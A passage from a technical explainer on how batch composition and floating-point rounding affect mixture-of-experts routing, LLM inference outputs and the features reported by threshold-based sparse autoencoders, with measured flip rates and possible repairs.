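With pools of 2,000 tokens, the loss is 0.036 higher in evaluation than in training, which raises the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 3.7%. With the larger pools, the difference is at most 0.005. For pools of more than 8,000 tokens, the evaluation losses are too close to rank.

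Threshold routing lowers the loss by about 0.05 compared with token choice, and by 0.067 in a larger model with 2.4 billion parameters. But it has almost no advantage over training expert choice with large pools and adding thresholds afterwards. In the larger model, the two had losses of 2.620 and 2.621. This similarity is encouraging for the standard treatment of BatchTopK.

### Why small pools leave a gap

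Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in the cutoff, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for a pool of N tokens. Suppose an expert should take one token in 16 and the tokens are independent. In a pool of 2,048, the number of tokens above the ideal threshold is typically 128 give or take 11, an error of about 9%. Expert choice must take exactly 128, so it moves the cutoff to make up the difference. In a pool of 524,288, the number is typically 32,768 give or take 175, an error of about 0.5%. Expert choice makes no sense for a pool of one token, because the expert would have to take a sixteenth of it.

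Noise may not be the only cause, because the pools differed in how correlated their tokens' expert scores were as well as in size. Each text was 2,048 tokens long, so the smallest pool was a single text, while the larger ones mixed several. If expert scores within a text were as correlated as the feature counts in the earlier examples (r = 0.1), one text would be equivalent to only about 10 independent tokens.

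Information about later tokens may also contribute. Sun and colleagues prove that this leak is limited, because later tokens can affect an expert's choices only through its cutoff. If the software stores the cutoff in 16 bits, the leak is at most 16 bits per expert for the whole pool, regardless of its size. The model has 11 such layers with 16 experts each, so when the pool is a single text, the limit is 2,816 bits, or about 1.4 bits per token. The gap of 0.036 is only about 0.05 bits per token, so some of the low training loss could reflect information about later tokens that is unavailable at inference. In a pool of 512,000 tokens, the limit falls to about 0.005 bits per token.

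The fluctuation estimated earlier is only about 1% for a shuffled BatchTopK batch, compared with 9% for the smallest of these pools. If the routing results carry over, converting to a fixed threshold should do very little harm on text like the training data.

### Where the comparison with SAEs breaks down

Expert choice and BatchTopK both select by rank in training and can use a threshold at inference. The threshold makes each decision independent of the rest of the batch, but the total number of selections is no longer fixed. Sun and colleagues' thresholds are closest to Levinson's, since each is set to match the rate at which one expert or feature should be active. A few extra active features don't cause memory problems in an SAE, but an expert that receives too many tokens can run out of memory, so Sun and colleagues limit each expert in training to between half and one and a half times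 its normal load.

The networks also differ in how they can exploit the batch. Batch normalization passes gradients from one input to another, so a classifier can learn to use the class of an image's partner. BatchTopK's mask passes no such gradient, and an SAE already receives the vector it has to reconstruct. Ioffe's result for paired images is therefore weak evidence that an SAE would overfit to correlated batches in the same way.

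Batch normalization and expert routing differ from an SAE mainly in that they are steps in the model's own computation. If another input in the batch changes them, every later layer receives different values and the final answer can change. An SAE normally only reads the activations, so a bad cutoff gives a wrong list of features but doesn't change the model's answer unless the researcher puts the reconstruction back into the model. A researcher who has saved the activations can also encode them again with a better threshold, while correcting a routing error requires running the model again.

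A fixed threshold in the SAE does not remove batch dependence from the model it is applied to, and some engineers now add such dependence on purpose. A mixture-of-experts model spends much of its generation time loading experts from memory. In Qwen3-30B, each token uses 8 of 128 experts, and a batch of 16 tokens would use about 82 different experts if the router spread them evenly. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this loading by guaranteeing each token only its few highest-scoring experts and filling its remaining places with experts already loaded for other tokens in the batch.

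With batches of 16, this reduced the time spent in the expert layers by 39% on Qwen3-30B and by 15% on Qwen3-235B, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Even so, the output for a token can depend heavily on the other tokens in its batch. When the method guaranteed three experts per token, Qwen3-30B scored 61.2% on a programming benchmark with the borrowed experts and 37.4% without them. A request that ran alone would have no experts to borrow, so an SAE reading the later layers would receive different activation vectors than if the same request ran in a batch.

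## Numerical batch dependence in the model under study

An SAE with a fixed threshold gives the same features for the same activation vector, apart from rounding in its own encoder. But a language model can produce different vectors for the same text in different batches. This happens even in models without expert routing, because the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The differences are usually tiny, but they can switch a feature on or off if its pre-activation is close to the threshold.

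### How the batch changes the sums

As the earlier example with 10²⁰ showed, the order of additions can change a rounded total. The size of the error depends on the number format. The standard 32-bit format, fp32, stores 23 binary digits of each number's fraction. Of the two common 16-bit formats, fp16 stores 10 and bf16 stores 7, because bf16 uses more of its bits to cover a wider range. Language models commonly run in bf16, where the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008, compared with 1.001 in fp16 and 1.0000001 in fp32.

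An activation vector is the result of many sums with thousands of terms each, and kernels split those sums in whatever way is fastest for the batch. Bao and colleagues describe an attention kernel that computes the number of pieces from the batch size. For long texts, it splits the sum into 64 pieces if a request runs alone and 9 if eight requests run together. They also found that 19 of 83 published AI-written kernels that handle batches were not batch invariant.

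Matrix multiplication has the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a large matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results differed by up to 1,669. The running totals in this example reach about a billion, so the relative error is around two parts in a million.

Even when a request runs alone, its output can vary, because servers often keep results for text they have already processed. If an attention kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, a new 128-token text needs four blocks. If the server has already stored results for 80 of those tokens, some kernels handle the 80 and the remaining 48 separately, which takes three blocks plus two.

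### One prompt, a thousand times

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B a thousand times, always taking the most probable token. This produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all thousand answers were the same.

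The 103rd token differed between runs even though the preceding text was identical, so the model's activations must already have differed when it computed that token. Identical text therefore does not show that the activations are identical.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of such differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025) found that the number and version of the GPUs contribute too.

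### Text classifiers in different batches

Text generation amplifies rounding errors, because one different token changes the input for every later token. A text classifier reads its input once, which is closer to how researchers usually collect activations for an SAE. Kasa and colleagues trained 180 classifiers, using four designs based on BERT or GPT-2, three sizes, five datasets and three random seeds. They analysed the 158 whose accuracy was clearly better than guessing.

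In fp32, changing only the shape of the batch changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved probabilities by less than 0.00001. In bf16, the same change shifted up to 56.7 percentage points of probability in a single prediction. That prediction kept its label, which is possible only with more than two classes, because a shift that large between two classes would reverse the decision.

Labels changed mostly where the two leading classes were nearly tied. In bf16, the rate of label changes fell from 30.6% for the closest ties to 0.18% where the two classes' scores differed by at least 0.25. Kasa and colleagues prove that a label cannot change if the gap between the two leading probabilities is more than twice the amount of probability that moves. All 375 label changes they observed in bf16 were consistent with this.

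Decisions based on a fixed threshold were less stable than labels. In one set of 799,620 comparisons, batch size changed no labels but changed some decisions about whether a probability was above a threshold. These changes were rare, but an SAE makes this kind of decision for every feature on every token.

Padding, which can shift the position numbers of the real tokens, had a much larger effect than rounding. With padding on the left, the GPT-2 classifiers changed about 20% of their labels when the padded length changed. BERT, which was padded on the right, changed no labels. Qwen3 also changed none in 29,463 comparisons, even with padding on the left, because its position method depends only on the distance between tokens.

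This is a practical risk because GPT-2 is still a standard model for testing SAEs. If a researcher pads GPT-2 prompts on the left without numbering the real tokens from zero, the SAE will receive quite different vectors. A large gap between class scores protected less well against padding than against rounding. When the leading score was ahead by at least 4, padding still changed 363 of about 121,000 decisions, while reduced precision and a move from GPU to CPU changed none in 3.65 million.

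Recomputing integer quantization scales from each batch caused a third kind of change. When Kasa and colleagues replaced only the other texts in the batch, 2.1% of labels changed in batches of 8 and 3.6% in batches of 256 for the GPT-2 classifiers that score the whole text under each class. With scales fixed in advance, the results were bit-identical. An SAE applied to a model with per-batch scales would therefore be exposed to structural batch dependence, whatever activation rule the SAE uses.

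### Why one test can mislead

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that numerical batch dependence can disappear at one text length and return at another. They ran a small Qwen2.5 model in bf16 on texts alone and in batches. The table shows how often batching changed the gap between the scores of the two most probable next tokens.

| Texts per batch | 256 tokens each | 288 tokens each | 320 tokens each | 384 tokens each | 512 tokens each |
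|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53.8% | 56.2% | 54.1% | 53.5% | 0% |
| 16 | 54.8% | 55.9% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 32 | 54.8% | 55.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A researcher who tested only texts of 512 tokens would conclude that the model was batch invariant. The zeros presumably occur where the kernel adds in the same order for both shapes. Choosing such a length is not a reliable fix, because the pattern is specific to one model, GPU and software library, and a software update could change it.

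A test can also miss batch dependence if it compares the wrong batch sizes. In another test, batches of 16, 32 and 64 all differed from single texts, but the differences had exactly the same statistics, which suggests that the three sizes shared one order of addition. Comparing 16 with 32 might therefore show no difference. A test should include single texts and the actual lengths and batch sizes of the planned analysis. It should also repeat one configuration unchanged, to rule out variation unrelated to the batch.

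### When a feature flips

Let w<sub>i</sub> be the encoder weights for feature i, and suppose rounding changes the activation vector from x to x + e. If the encoder's own rounding is negligible, the feature's pre-activation changes by

$$\Delta z_i = w_i \cdot e, \qquad |\Delta z_i| \le \|w_i\|\,\|e\|$$

The feature can flip only if the threshold θ lies between the old and new values, which requires

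$$|z_i - \theta| \le |\Delta z_i|$$

Rounding cannot switch off a feature whose pre-activation exceeds the threshold θ by more than the numerical error. But when a feature does flip, its value changes by at least θ, however small the error. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used BatchTopK SAEs with fixed thresholds between 0.741 and 0.787. With a threshold of 0.785, if a feature's pre-activation is 0.786 in one batch and 0.784 in another, its value drops from 0.786 to zero. With ReLU, the value would have changed by only 0.002.

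How often this happens depends on the size of e. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured e at four depths of three language models, using batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. In bf16, changing the batch size typically moved the activation vectors for the last prompt token by 1.3% of their length in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0% in Qwen3-8B and 0.5% in Gemma-3-4B. In fp16, the change was about one-eighth as large for the two models that could run in it. In fp32, nearly all the Llama and Qwen vectors were identical bit for bit, and Gemma's moved by about 0.00005%.

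These figures give a rough estimate of flips per token. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each about 1 in size, has a length of about 64, so a 1% error has a length of about 0.64. That error could shift the pre-activation of a feature with unit-length weights by up to 0.64, but if it points in a random direction, the typical shift is only 0.64/√4,096 = 0.01. With 40 pre-activations per unit of value near the threshold, as in the earlier examples, each token would have about 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 flips. The rate would fall to about 0.05 flips per token in fp16 and to one flip in 50,000 tokens at Gemma's fp32 error.

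The bf16 figure could be too low, because Khatri found that the errors tend to be larger along the directions where activations vary most, and features probably read those directions. It could also be too high if few pre-activations lie near the threshold. Still, the calculation suggests that flips in bf16 are common enough to check for, but that most active features stay on.

### Indirect measurements

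As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published measurements of how often changing only the batch flips SAE features. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) covers a related topic, but it simulates coarser model weights and doesn't vary the batch.

Khatri's test used probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations. When the batch size or number format changed, 0.076% of the probes' classifications of prompts changed. In fp32, varying only the batch size changed no classifications in 201,960 evaluations. A probe has one decision boundary and an SAE has thousands, so the rate of changes per token should be higher for an SAE. The change in accuracy understated the number of changed classifications by a factor of two to nine, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. L0 has the same weakness, since it stays constant when one feature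 switches on and another switches off.

Verdicts changed far more often when the model had generated different text. In bf16, changing the batch size caused the generated text to diverge by the 20th token in 25% of cases, and 12.9% of verdicts changed on texts that had diverged. Researchers can avoid this larger problem by saving the generated tokens and rerunning the model on them.

Selecting the k largest entries of an activation vector is a closer parallel to an SAE. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) compared the 128 largest entries of a model's final vector during token-by-token generation with those from a single pass over the finished text. In the worst cases, 9 of the 128 differed in bf16 and 1 in fp32. Across different GPUs and attention kernels, up to 25 differed in bf16. Typical mismatch counts were about a tenth of the worst ones.

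The mismatches came from entries near the cutoff, as the argument about margins predicts. These entries aren't SAE features, and Ong and colleagues compared two ways of processing a text instead of two batch sizes. But live monitoring and later review process text in those two ways, so they can disagree about borderline features even with a fixed threshold.

*Exact Sparse Assignment with Costly Target Embeddings* (2026) reports that encoding the same text in different batches in fp16 changed its coordinates by up to about 0.001. This was enough to change the outcome of a matching problem with two almost equally good solutions.

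The closest measurement on an actual SAE concerns precision. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) trained a TopK SAE on fp32 activations from GPT-2, then gave it activations from the same model run in bf16. The feature values had a correlation of 0.998 with the originals. This suggests that strong activations changed little, but a fair number of features could still have flipped between zero and nonzero. For a rare feature with a typical value of 2, flips between zero and 0.8 in about 2% of its activations would be enough to lower the correlation to 0.998.

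Rounding seems to matter much more when researchers train an SAE on the activations. Yeung changed about 15,000 of the 15 billion numbers in a training set by the smallest step fp32 allows and trained the SAE again from the same seed. Only 70.5% of the original features had a close match in the new SAE, compared with 100% when the data were identical and 23% when the seed changed. A looser matching standard raised the figure to 89.8%, so most of the missing features had shifted rather than vanished.

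These training runs were short, and Yeung did not vary the batch. Still, two teams that collect bf16 activations at different batch sizes should not expect to train the same SAE, even if everything else is the same.

### Repairs and their costs

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order for every batch. This makes an input's results bit-identical across batches, but only if every operation has such a kernel, including the SAE's encoder. This order also gives slightly different results from the standard kernels, so a researcher should use the same kernels throughout a study.

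Estimates of the slowdown vary. Thinking Machines Lab lost about 20% of its matrix-multiplication speed, but *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a 63% loss for the lab's kernel on a different GPU setup. It also reports that a server running 11 requests dropped from 931 to 415 tokens per second if just one request needed deterministic output, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

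Fixing the batch shape lets a server keep the fast kernels. The system built by Zhao and colleagues processes each prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches padded to a constant size. It relies on kernels that give a request the same result in any slot, and it replaces or restricts the few that don't. Results may still differ across hardware, software versions, number formats or ways of dividing the model between GPUs. For offline research, the simplest version is to run every text alone with the same settings, which is slow but needs no special software.

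Gond and colleagues' method generates tokens with the fast kernels, then checks them in groups by recomputing them at a fixed shape. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched. More than half of requests needed no correction. The method guarantees that the tokens are reproducible, but not the activations from the fast pass, so an SAE should take its input from the recomputation.

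Recomputing only the doubtful cases would save less compute for an SAE than for a classifier, because an SAE has so many features. Kasa and colleagues recomputed the 22% of classifier predictions with the smallest margins and caught all 44 label changes in their test. For the SAE, the rough calculation above gives an average of 0.8 features per token within 0.01 of the threshold. If those features were scattered at random across tokens, about 55% of tokens would need recomputing.

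Higher precision reduces the error, but the order of addition can still vary. Switching from bf16 to fp16 takes no extra memory, but fp16 covers a smaller range of values. Gemma-3-4B exceeded that range in Khatri's experiments and produced invalid numbers in most of the layers tested. fp32 avoids this problem but needs about twice the memory and computation.

| Repair | What it guarantees | Reported cost |
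|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Identical bits in every batch, for the operations covered | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests (Thinking Machines Lab); 88.4 ms per generation step instead of 19.4 (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Fixed shapes with padding | Identical outputs on the same hardware and software | 32.6 ms per step instead of 19.4 (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Verified recomputation | Identical tokens | Grows with the share of requests that need it (Gond and colleagues) |
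| fp32 | Smaller errors, but not identical bits | About twice the memory and computation (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty) |
| Reporting distance from the threshold | No change in the output, but shows which features could flip | A few extra runs to measure the error |

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also fine-tuned models to widen the gap between their two leading tokens, which reduced token flips by 35%. This is no use for interpretability because it changes the model under study, though it may suit a company serving a model.

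Reporting each feature's distance from the threshold takes the least work and can be combined with any of the other options. A researcher can run a sample of texts at several batch sizes, record how far each feature's pre-activation moves, and mark any feature whose distance from the threshold is within that range. A few runs may not reveal the largest possible error, so the range should be somewhat wider than the movement observed. Huang and colleagues group active features by their margin above the TopK cutoff, and the same grouping works with a fixed threshold. The grouping should also include inactive features just below the threshold, since rounding can switch those on. With θ = 2.1 and a range of 0.05, a feature at 5.0 is safe to report as active, while one at 2.11 should carry a warning that it may be inactive in another batch.
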